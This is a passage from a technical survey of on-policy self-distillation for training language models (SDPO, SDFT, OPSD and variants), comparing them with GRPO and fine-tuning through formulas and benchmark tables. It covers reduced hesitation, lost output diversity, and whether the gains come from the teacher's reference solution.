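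Hübotter and colleagues also tried tasks where the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, so the teacher had only the student's own successful attempts to use. The tasks were science questions in four subjects and a set of tool-use requests, with separate questions for testing. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67% over two models and five tasks, and SDPO's responses were about a third as long. About 70% of the total difference in scores came from chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better on biology with both models.

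The informed teacher can also write its own solutions. When the researchers fine-tuned the student on the successful ones, it scored 42.7% on the programming problems, 6 points below SDPO, although both students learned from a teacher with extra information. Scoring the student's own text thus seems to help more than giving it better text to copy. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same on tool use.

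The most unusual use of SDPO is on a single problem that the model can hardly solve. GRPO learns nothing there until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from error messages from the start. On nine very hard programming problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation in which the model kept seeing its earlier feedback. The average number of attempts over these nine problems fell from 2,180 to 1,739. The paper's headline figure, a threefold saving in attempts, applies at only one point on the curve of success rate against attempts. Repeated sampling was faster on 8 of the full set of 19 hard problems.

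### New skills and facts with SDFT

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills, one at a time. They also measured its average score on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

| New skill | Before training | Fine-tuning | SDFT | General score after fine-tuning | General score after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
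| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT did better than fine-tuning on every new skill, but it made a larger difference to how well the model retained what it already knew. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, fine-tuning on each new skill undid the previous one, while SDFT largely preserved them. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reaches a partly similar conclusion in theory, finding that under its assumptions self-distillation and fine-tuning differ little when the model has only one task to learn.

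SDFT can also teach facts. The model learned from questions and answers based on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. After SDFT, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

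A model that writes long reasoning gets worse when it is trained to imitate demonstrations without reasoning. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers of this kind lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT used the same answers but raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, because its targets came from a copy of the model that still reasoned at length.

The student also picked up habits that make sense only for the teacher. It sometimes began a response with "Based on the text...", although its prompt contained no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this. Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it would not remove subtler habits of this kind later in the response.

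SDPO and SDFT both worked better with larger models. SDFT did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but was 4 points ahead at 7 billion and 7 points ahead at 14 billion. SDPO fell behind GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Both groups say this is because the teacher must make good use of its prompt, which small models do badly. OPSD did not show this trend. By step 100 it had improved the smallest model by 5.4 points and the larger two by 0.2 and 1.6. The tasks may account for the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided mathematics and programming because their models already had special training in them, and a large Qwen3 model may have little left to learn from ordinary worked solutions.

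### What the method costs

In the mathematics experiments, OPSD generated at most 1,024 tokens per problem at each step. GRPO generated eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each, so its maximum was 125 times as large. GRPO also ran for 500 steps, compared with 100 for OPSD.

The saving in computing time is much smaller, because the teacher must also process every rollout. Robert and Qader cite a measurement with Qwen3-8B at an equal budget, where one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2. Hübotter and colleagues measured only a small overhead for SDPO. A network can score all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate them one after another, so the extra pass adds relatively little time when responses are long. With short responses or small models, it takes up a larger share of each step. OPSD's advantage therefore comes from short rollouts and few steps, and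 it would shrink on tasks that need long rollouts.

Self-distillation takes more computation and time than plain fine-tuning, which generates no text during training. SDFT needed about 2.5 times the computation and four times the time.

### When the informed copy is a good target

Matching a teacher improves the student only if the teacher's behaviour is better. Shenfeld and colleagues turn this into a precise assumption. Let π_k be the model's current distribution over whole responses, and suppose that training should raise the reward r without moving far from π_k:

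$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting r = β log(π\*Z/π_k) into the objective gives β log Z(x) − βD(π‖π\*), which is largest when π equals π\*.

For example, suppose the student solves the derivative problem in a quarter of its attempts, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct response by e², or about 7.4, and the success rate rises to 71%. Correct responses keep their proportions relative to each other, so if nine in ten of them used the power rule before, nine in ten still do.

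The assumption is that the informed copy already behaves like this improved model:

$$p_T(y\mid x,z)\approx\pi^*(y\mid x).$$

If so, minimising the reverse KL to the teacher is the same as reinforcement learning with the reward log p_T(y | x, z) − log π_k(y | x), up to a scale and a constant. The reward needs no grader and splits into one term per token. In the four-word example, "14" would get log(0.85/0.40) = +0.75 and "12" would get −1.79.

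Any teacher, even one that always answers 12, is the best policy for the reward that the formula derives from it, so this algebra does not show that the reward is related to correctness. Experiments are needed to tell whether the informed copy is a good teacher.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the tool-use task to check whether the teacher earns nearly the highest possible reward and stays close to the original model. With a demonstration in its prompt, the model's success rate rose from 42% to 100%, and the reasoning was sound in all 50 responses they read. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The perfect score is weak evidence because the model could get it by copying the correct tool call from the demonstration, so the sound reasoning is better evidence. The divergence figures compare the teacher with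 only one alternative, so they don't show that it is the closest good policy.

We can also expect the assumption to fail in part. A copy that has just read a solution using the power rule will probably favour the power rule, whereas π\* doesn't change the student's balance between correct methods. In the drawer game, the informed teacher never peeks, but π\* would peek more often than the student does now because it depends only on what the student sees.

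SDPO's results on its hardest problems suggest that the teacher can guide training usefully without being close to optimal. On most of these problems, the informed copy never wrote a correct solution at the start of training, yet training on its scores eventually led to solutions. It was enough that the error message made some wrong steps less likely. *iSDFT* (2026) makes the related criticism that SDFT's loss treats the teacher as the complete solution at every position.

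A reward can help correct a teacher that pushes the student in the wrong direction. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the GRPO and SDPO advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO. This did much better than SDPO alone for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, whose retrospective judgement is poor, but slightly worse for Qwen3-8B.

### Rules and experience as the hidden context

The same method can move general instructions from a prompt into a model's weights, which researchers call context distillation. The older form is off-policy. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), a model wrote reasoning with safety rules in its prompt, and OpenAI then trained it on that reasoning without the rules. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the text instead, and as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out, nothing else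 in the loss has to change. A prompt of medical instructions raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on medical questions from 59.4% to 66.4%. Without the prompt, the model reached 71.0% after off-policy distillation and 76.3% after on-policy distillation. The students could beat the prompted model because they had also practised on training questions. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints by test accuracy, so the scores are somewhat too high. They also distilled lessons that Qwen3-8B had drawn from its own attempts at mathematics problems, without any reference answers, and raised its accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. Fixed instructions avoid the averaging problem that reference solutions can cause, because the teacher sees the same rules for every problem. Each prefix therefore has only one teacher distribution, which a student with enough capacity can match exactly.

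## What the teacher is shown, and what the student loses

Each problem has its own reference solution, which reveals the answer. A teacher shown this solution has little uncertainty, so it assigns low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe" in the student's rollout. Training then lowers the student's probabilities for these words too. Several groups report that the student afterwards checks its work less, backtracks less often, and gets worse at hard mathematics.

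### Why "wait" gets a negative score

In the simpler version of self-distillation, each word v in the rollout gets the score log p_T(v) − log p_S(v). If teacher and student share their weights, the score is

$$u(v)=\log\frac{p(v\mid x,z,y_{<n})}{p(v\mid x,y_{<n})},$$

where x is the problem, z the reference and y₍<ₙ₎ the text so far. This is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the reference, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, point out. By Bayes' rule, it also measures how much the word would raise the probability of the reference for a reader who had not seen it. Words typical of someone who already has the solution therefore score well.

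Suppose the student has correctly written "f′(x) = 6x + 2" and there are three possible next words.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| Maybe | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.92 |

The derivative is right here, so checking it is unnecessary. But the student can't always tell this rollout from one where it has made a mistake, and the same habit of checking would catch that mistake.

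An ideal teacher would raise the probability of "wait" after a mistake and lower it elsewhere. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) shows a rollout in which the student was heading for a wrong answer and wrote "But wait", yet the informed teacher lowered both words, with scores of −1.96 and −4.97. In a rollout that reached the right answer, the teacher gave one "but" a score of −12.70.

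Shen, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2025. The words "Given", "Assign" and "holds" scored high, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" scored very low. The researchers then added the signal to GRPO with its sign reversed, so that the student moved away from the informed teacher. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 57.4% with GRPO alone, 30.6% with the usual signal added and 65.7% with the reversed signal. The corresponding scores for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that writes long reasoning were much closer together, at 64.1%, 62.6% and 66.2%.

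These results suggest that the usual signal has the wrong sign on many important words. They don't show that hesitation words are the important ones, because reversing the sign affects every word and may help just by encouraging exploration. Moving the student away from the teacher also has no natural end point, so the researchers had to limit the signal and switch it off whenever the teacher's entropy fell too low.

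### Lost expressions of uncertainty

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much less a model hesitates in its own responses when it is shown the reference. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (R1-Distill-7B) and 100 problems that it sometimes solved. They counted ten hesitation words, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check". The last column below gives the average count divided by the average response length.

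| Added to the problem | Correct | Tokens | Hesitation words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Hesitation words become less common mostly because the responses are shorter, but they also become rarer relative to the length of the text. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%, compared with 51.0% after fine-tuning on 800 correct unaided responses.

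Responses written with a solution in view differ from unaided ones in more than their expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) removes this confound by using no reference. The study prompted two models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct responses. Scores on AIME 2024 fell for both models, from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, though these drops amount to only two and four questions out of thirty.

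Kim and colleagues also trained on-policy with SDPO, giving the teacher full solutions. R1-Distill-7B lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score and 15% of its score on AMC 2023, an easier competition, while GRPO slightly improved both. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw solutions without their reasoning traces. To test whether suppressing hesitation lowers scores, they ran GRPO with a penalty on every hesitation word, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. Suppressing hesitation can therefore lower scores by itself, but it may not explain all of the loss under SDPO.

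SDPO had also shortened responses in chemistry, where scores rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the same types appear in training and testing. Their mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and they tested on competitions outside it. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to hurt the training score. On the competitions, SDPO lowered the model's scores at every training set size, and the smallest sets lowered them most. A student can drop its checks if the questions are always of the same kinds, but it needs them on unfamiliar ones.

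SDPO and SDFT worked better with a teacher that was updated slowly than with a frozen one. But in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, even slow updates shortened responses and lowered scores, probably because the teacher becomes more confident as the student does.

### Thinking models and long responses

Kaur and colleagues studied thinking models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They trained five of these models on about 15,000 problems and showed the teacher the full reference solution. They cut off rollouts after 4,096 tokens in training but allowed up to 38,912 in testing, where they sampled 16 responses per problem. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

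| Model | Before OPSD | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

The harm depends on how many tokens the model may write. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, presumably because shorter responses are more likely to finish within the limit. At 32,000 tokens or more, the advantage shrank or reversed. A model given the solution also writes short responses and still gets the answers right, but the student learns its brevity more reliably than its accuracy.

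To test whether the 4,096-token training limit had simply taught the students to write less, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the same limit and Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher received only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also received the solution. Both runs had the same limit, so it can't explain the difference. A teacher that received only the final answer also did less harm than one that received the full solution, and kept the student close to its original score and length.

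The loss also depends on whether thinking mode is on during training. Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when trained with thinking mode on, but scored 59.0% when trained with it off and tested with it on. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues, who also turned thinking mode off for the student's rollouts, saw no such losses.

The evidence that the drop happens because students hesitate less is weaker. When the teacher for a thinking model had the full solution in its prompt, it was undecided much less often. The share of positions where its most likely word had a probability below 25% fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For a model without long reasoning, that share stayed near 6%. But the trained students' wording changed much less. Per 1,000 tokens, words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35, backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. Kaur and colleagues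 say their measurements don't establish a cause.

Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, counted hesitation words in responses to AIME problems during OPSD training. The total fell from 73,000 to 40,000 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 71,000 to 115,000 in R1-Distill-7B, almost entirely because "wait" went from 34,000 to 83,000. Kim and colleagues had seen hesitation fall in R1-Distill-7B under SDPO. Shen, Tong and colleagues suspect that the increase is empty repetition, since accuracy did not improve. A count of "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much a model reconsiders.

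In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to correct the teacher directly. They find two directions in the model's activations, one linked to mentioning a reference and the other to reconsidering a step. While the teacher computes its targets, they suppress the first and strengthen the second. The resulting students reconsidered about as often as the original model and cited a nonexistent reference no more often. They also solved more competition problems than students trained with ordinary OPSD.

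### Fewer different solutions

A student can also become more accurate on average while finding fewer different solutions. Researchers detect this by comparing success on one attempt with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In figures Robert and Qader quote for Qwen3-8B on science questions, self-distillation raised success on one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered success within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

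The figures come from Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, who study the case where the teacher sees a correct response z, usually one of the student's own. They show that under reverse KL, with a penalty of strength β for leaving the original model π₀, the best student gives each response y a probability proportional to

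$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\;e^{\,m(y)/(1+\beta)},\qquad m(y)=\operatorname{avg}_z\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x,z)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here m is again the pointwise mutual information, but computed for whole responses and averaged over demonstrations. It takes the place of the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward, which is the same for all correct responses, m is higher for those that resemble the most likely demonstrations.

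For example, suppose the student solves the derivative problem with the power rule 90% of the time and with the limit definition otherwise. Demonstrations drawn from its successes have the same proportions. If the teacher uses the demonstrated method with probability 0.99, the formula with β = 0 raises the power rule's share to 97.5%. Showing the same teacher fresh demonstrations from that student would raise the share to 98.7%. With β = 1, the first round would raise it only to 95%. Forward KL would leave the share at about 89%, because its best student is the ordinary average of the teachers, so this argument applies less directly to OPSD. But OPSD usually has one fixed reference per problem, which can favour a single method in another way.

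Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the effect on a task where Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph with two targets. Some routes to a target were shorter and easier than others. The self-distilled model did well on new graphs of the same kind, but it solved none of the graphs in which the researchers had removed a connection on the way to one of the targets, apparently because it had learned only the easy routes. Models trained with GRPO kept more variety in their routes, especially when they were also rewarded for using different ones.

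Students can also lose variety when the teacher has no hidden information. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation from a larger model without hidden answers also improves success on one attempt but leaves the student's pass@16 well below the teacher's. Self-distillation does not always reduce variety, and in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), repeated OPSD raised pass@8. The studies differ in tasks, models and teacher contexts, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these factors.

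Entropy would be easier to monitor than pass@k, but it can be high even when a model always uses the same method, because the wording can still vary. Robert and Qader report that the self-distilled Qwen3-8B had higher entropy per token than the GRPO model, despite producing a narrower range of solutions.

### Answers, hints and critiques compared

If a full solution makes the teacher too confident, a less revealing context might teach better. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, gave the teacher five kinds of context in otherwise identical OPSD runs:

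- the full solution
- the name of a method or theorem
- a description of the problem that suggests no method
- the problem's category alone
- the final answer alone

A large model wrote the three kinds of hint from the reference solution and was told not to include the answer. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the three competitions that Kaur and colleagues used.

| Model | Before | Solution | Method | Description | Category | Answer |
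|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

For the two larger models, every hint did slightly better than the full solution, and the final answer did about equally well. The smallest model did best with the full solution, perhaps because it couldn't make much use of an abstract hint. The differences are small, but for both larger models the description and the category also beat the solution when averaged over three training runs. The gains over the untrained model are less certain, because each score is the best of eight checkpoints, chosen separately for each competition.

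Every context improved every model, whereas Kaur and colleagues found losses in some settings. Thinking mode may explain the difference, because Tian and colleagues trained on rollouts with it off, and Kaur and colleagues also found no loss in that setting. A category of about 18 tokens worked nearly as well as a whole solution, or better, which is more puzzling. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) even reports competitive results with a solution to a different problem.

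Giving the teacher the full solution moved it furthest from the student at every model size, but was the best context only for the smallest model. Penaloza and colleagues had found that a larger initial divergence generally predicted a worse student. Tian and colleagues found no consistent order, so divergence alone is not enough to choose a context.

*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried five contexts with a stronger model as the teacher, and the final answer did much worse than step hints that left out the working. Robert and Qader quote three of the scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The student reached 63.0% when the teacher saw no hidden information, 59.5% when it saw the final answer and 71.3% when it saw the step hints. For the derivative problem, such a hint might be "differentiate, then substitute 2", without 6x + 2 or 14. These hints also worked better than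 hints that carried out each step.

Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest context, and this result supports them. The two self-distillation studies do not, since the answer alone did less harm than a full solution in one and worked about as well as a full solution in the other. A context that distracts a stronger teacher can harm the student more, because that teacher has abilities to pass on even without hidden information, whereas in self-distillation the teacher's only advantage is its context. Yu and colleagues also found that hints given only to the teacher helped early in training, but that performance later declined and entropy collapsed.

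Another option is to show the teacher a critique of the student's attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model compared each attempt with the reference solution. It copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, staying close to the student's approach. The self-teacher then received this critique instead of the solution. The table shows results in percent for Qwen3-1.7B on 30 held-out problems, with 12 attempts at each.

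| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Self-distillation with the solution | 30.6 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Self-distillation with the critique | 35.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 |

The scores for individual words may explain why the critique helped. The teacher gave negative scores to almost every word of a fully correct rollout when its prompt contained the reference solution, because that solution used different phrasing and notation. When its prompt contained the critique, the teacher gave positive scores to correct steps and sharply negative scores to the words after a mistake.

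Part of this contrast is mathematical. For any context fixed before the student writes, the expected score of the student's next word is the negative of the reverse KL, so it is never positive. In the three-word example, it is −0.40. This limit does not apply to a critique, because a critique contains the student's own words, which the teacher can copy. Copying may also make the student more confident in whatever wording it used. This fits the results, in which the critique improved the most common answer much more than the share of problems solved at least once.

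The evidence is thin, because one problem is worth 3.3 points in the last two columns and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on that measure. The critique also brings in the judgement of a much larger model, so the gain may not come from the critique's form alone.

The teacher's targets also depend on which correct solution it is shown. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, gave the teacher two correct solutions to the same problem and compared its targets for the same rollout. In one example, the teacher's five most likely words under each solution had only one word in common. They propose hiding different parts of a solution and averaging the teacher's predictions over four of these partial views. This made the targets less dependent on the choice of solution for 80.4% of 500 problems, and students trained this way outperformed students trained with standard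 OPSD.

### Purified OPSD

Shen, Tong and colleagues keep the full solution in the teacher's prompt but try to subtract its unwanted influence. After the student writes a rollout, three copies of the original model score it:

1. The teacher, π_T, sees the problem and the reference solution.
2. A solution-only copy, π_R, sees the reference solution but not the problem.
3. A problem-only copy, π₀, sees what the student sees.

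For each possible next word v, the method calculates how much the problem adds to what the solution alone predicts:

$$\delta(v)=\log\pi_T(v)-\log\pi_R(v).$$

It subtracts the average of δ over the vocabulary and smoothly limits extreme values to between −10 and 10. The student's target is then

$$P(v)\propto\pi_0(v)\,\exp\big(\delta(v)/\beta\big).$$

The target starts from the problem-only model's predictions and changes them only where the problem makes a difference. The strength β is usually 1, and a larger value keeps the target closer to π₀.

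In the earlier example, the teacher lowered "wait" from 20% to 2%. If the solution-only copy also gives it 2%, and matches the teacher's probabilities for the other two words, δ is zero for all three. The target for "wait" is then the original 20%, so the student keeps its habit of checking.

But the subtraction can remove useful corrections. Suppose the student has written "6·2 + 2 =" and gives 14 a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives it 85%. The reference solution contains the same line, so the solution-only copy would probably also give 14 a probability of 85%, and the subtraction would return the target to 40%. Shen, Tong and colleagues call δ the part of the signal that remains useful without a reference, but its definition does not guarantee this.

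Their diagnosis of standard OPSD also needs care. They split the teacher's signal into log π_R − log p_S, which they attribute to the solution, and a remainder, δ. The first part was larger than the whole signal because δ partly cancelled it. They interpret this as memorization of the reference. However, log π_R appears in the two parts with opposite signs. If π_R, the solution-only copy, predicts badly because it can't see the problem, both parts grow and cancel, even if the student memorizes nothing.

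The results are more convincing than the diagnosis. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the three competitions after training on 10,000 problems.

| Model | Before | Standard OPSD | Purified OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

Each method's score in a competition came from the best of four checkpoints, yet standard OPSD still fell below the original model every time. A second training set gave similar results, except that standard OPSD slightly improved Qwen3-8B. The purified version kept the number of hesitation words near its original level in the two models where the researchers counted them, and added less than 10% to training time. In an independent test, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* also found that the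 purified version preserved accuracy better over longer training.

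## Whether the gains come from the reference

A student can improve after on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) without learning anything from the hidden solution. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the teacher has the worked solution and thinking mode on, and the student has neither. Either difference could cause the gain, and so could having any worked mathematics in the prompt.

To separate these causes, researchers repeat the training, changing only the reference. For the derivative problem, the teacher gets the correct solution in one run and only the problem in another (a problem-only teacher). In a third run, it gets the solution to a different problem, such as the one about ordering powers (a shuffled reference). If the student learns from the solution itself, the first run should produce the best student.

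A problem-only teacher must differ from the student in some other way to teach it anything. If they share the same weights, prompt and thinking mode, they give every word the same probability, so the derivative p_S(v) − p_T(v) is always zero and the student doesn't change.

The runs must also be compared at the same training step. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tried applying the loss to later parts of long rollouts and seemed to gain four points. But they had stopped the new versions at step 25 and the old one at step 50. When they compared them all at step 25, the gain was less than one point.

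### Practised problems and new ones

SDPO's main programming result does not show whether the model got better at new problems, because Hübotter and colleagues held back only some of each problem's tests, not whole problems.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. They trained each model four times with SDPO and four times with GRPO, for 200 steps each time. The table shows the average change in the percentage of problems solved.

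| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO probably did well on the held-back tests because all the tests for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them will usually pass the rest.

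Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced the original comparison. After 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues had stopped, SDPO led GRPO for all three models on the problems they had trained on. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps for the two Qwen3 models but not for OLMo. Splitting the set leaves only about 65 problems for training, which makes memorization easy, but GRPO trained on the same problems and still improved on new ones.

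They also trained Qwen3-8B on one science subject or on tool use, then tested it on all five domains. The last two columns show the average change on the four domains not used in training.

| Trained on | Own domain, before | Own domain, SDPO | Own domain, GRPO | Other domains, SDPO | Other domains, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
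| Materials | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Within the training domain, the two methods did about equally well on average (66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO). But training with SDPO on any science subject made the model worse outside that subject. After training on physics, its tool-use score fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though this figure varied a lot between runs. These results fit Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that SDPO works best when training and test questions are of the same few types.

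### Correct, missing and shuffled references

For OPSD, Adhinarta and colleagues kept the student's thinking mode off during training and varied the teacher's reference. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 after training with a thinking teacher. Each score is an average over four runs at the checkpoint that did best on these tests.

| Model | Thinking mode in testing | Before | Correct reference | No reference | Shuffled reference |
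|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 34.4 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 62.4 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 63.1 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 67.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 10.1 | 19.5 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 18.0 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 19.3 | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 21.8 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 52.1 |

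The reference made little difference when thinking mode was on in testing, as in Zhao and colleagues' main results. When thinking mode was off, the correct reference was never the best choice. For the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the reference lowered the score by 11 points, but a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as the right one. Both controls are needed because the drop alone would suggest that the gain came from having the right solution.

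*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an audit by Haoyi Qiu and Akshat Agarwal of Meta and UCLA, found that removing the reference had the opposite effect at this size. They used the same combination of thinking modes and tested on five competitions with thinking mode off. After 100 steps, students of teachers that saw only the problem were ahead by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. The 1.4-point difference is within the noise.

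The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Adhinarta and colleagues removed the solution but left the rest of the teacher's prompt unchanged, while Qiu and Agarwal gave the problem-only teacher exactly the same text as the student. Hossain and colleagues had found that leaving an empty space for a reference in the prompt made a Qwen3-4B teacher worse. The first two studies also chose their checkpoints differently.

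A solution to another problem can work better than the correct one. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. Its average over the same three competitions rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher had correct solutions, and to 41.4% when the teacher had solutions to other problems. They then gave a Qwen3-4B teacher a range of contexts.

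| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One fixed algebra solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| The same solution without the error | 28.5 |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| The correct solution | 23.1 |
| (Student before training) | 18.7 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| The correct final answer only | 15.3 |
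| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

The student did best when the teacher saw a substantial piece of mathematics, whether or not it was relevant or correct. However, each score comes from one training run. The last row is also odd, because a teacher identical to the student should have left the student unchanged. Something else must have differed between the two, perhaps the layout of their prompts, and the same difference could have affected the other rows.

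Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also kept thinking mode off for both models in some runs. On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with correct solutions and to 67.6% with shuffled ones. At the same model size, Adhinarta and colleagues saw almost no gain with a non-thinking teacher when they also tested with thinking mode off (from 19.3% to between 19.1% and 20.4%). It is unclear why these results differ.

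The instructions that accompany a reference may also matter. In their version, Qiu and Agarwal instruct the teacher to explore different approaches and to backtrack if something fails. A shuffled reference comes with the same instructions, and these could make the teacher's targets more useful whatever the solution contains.

### How a thinking teacher can help without a reference

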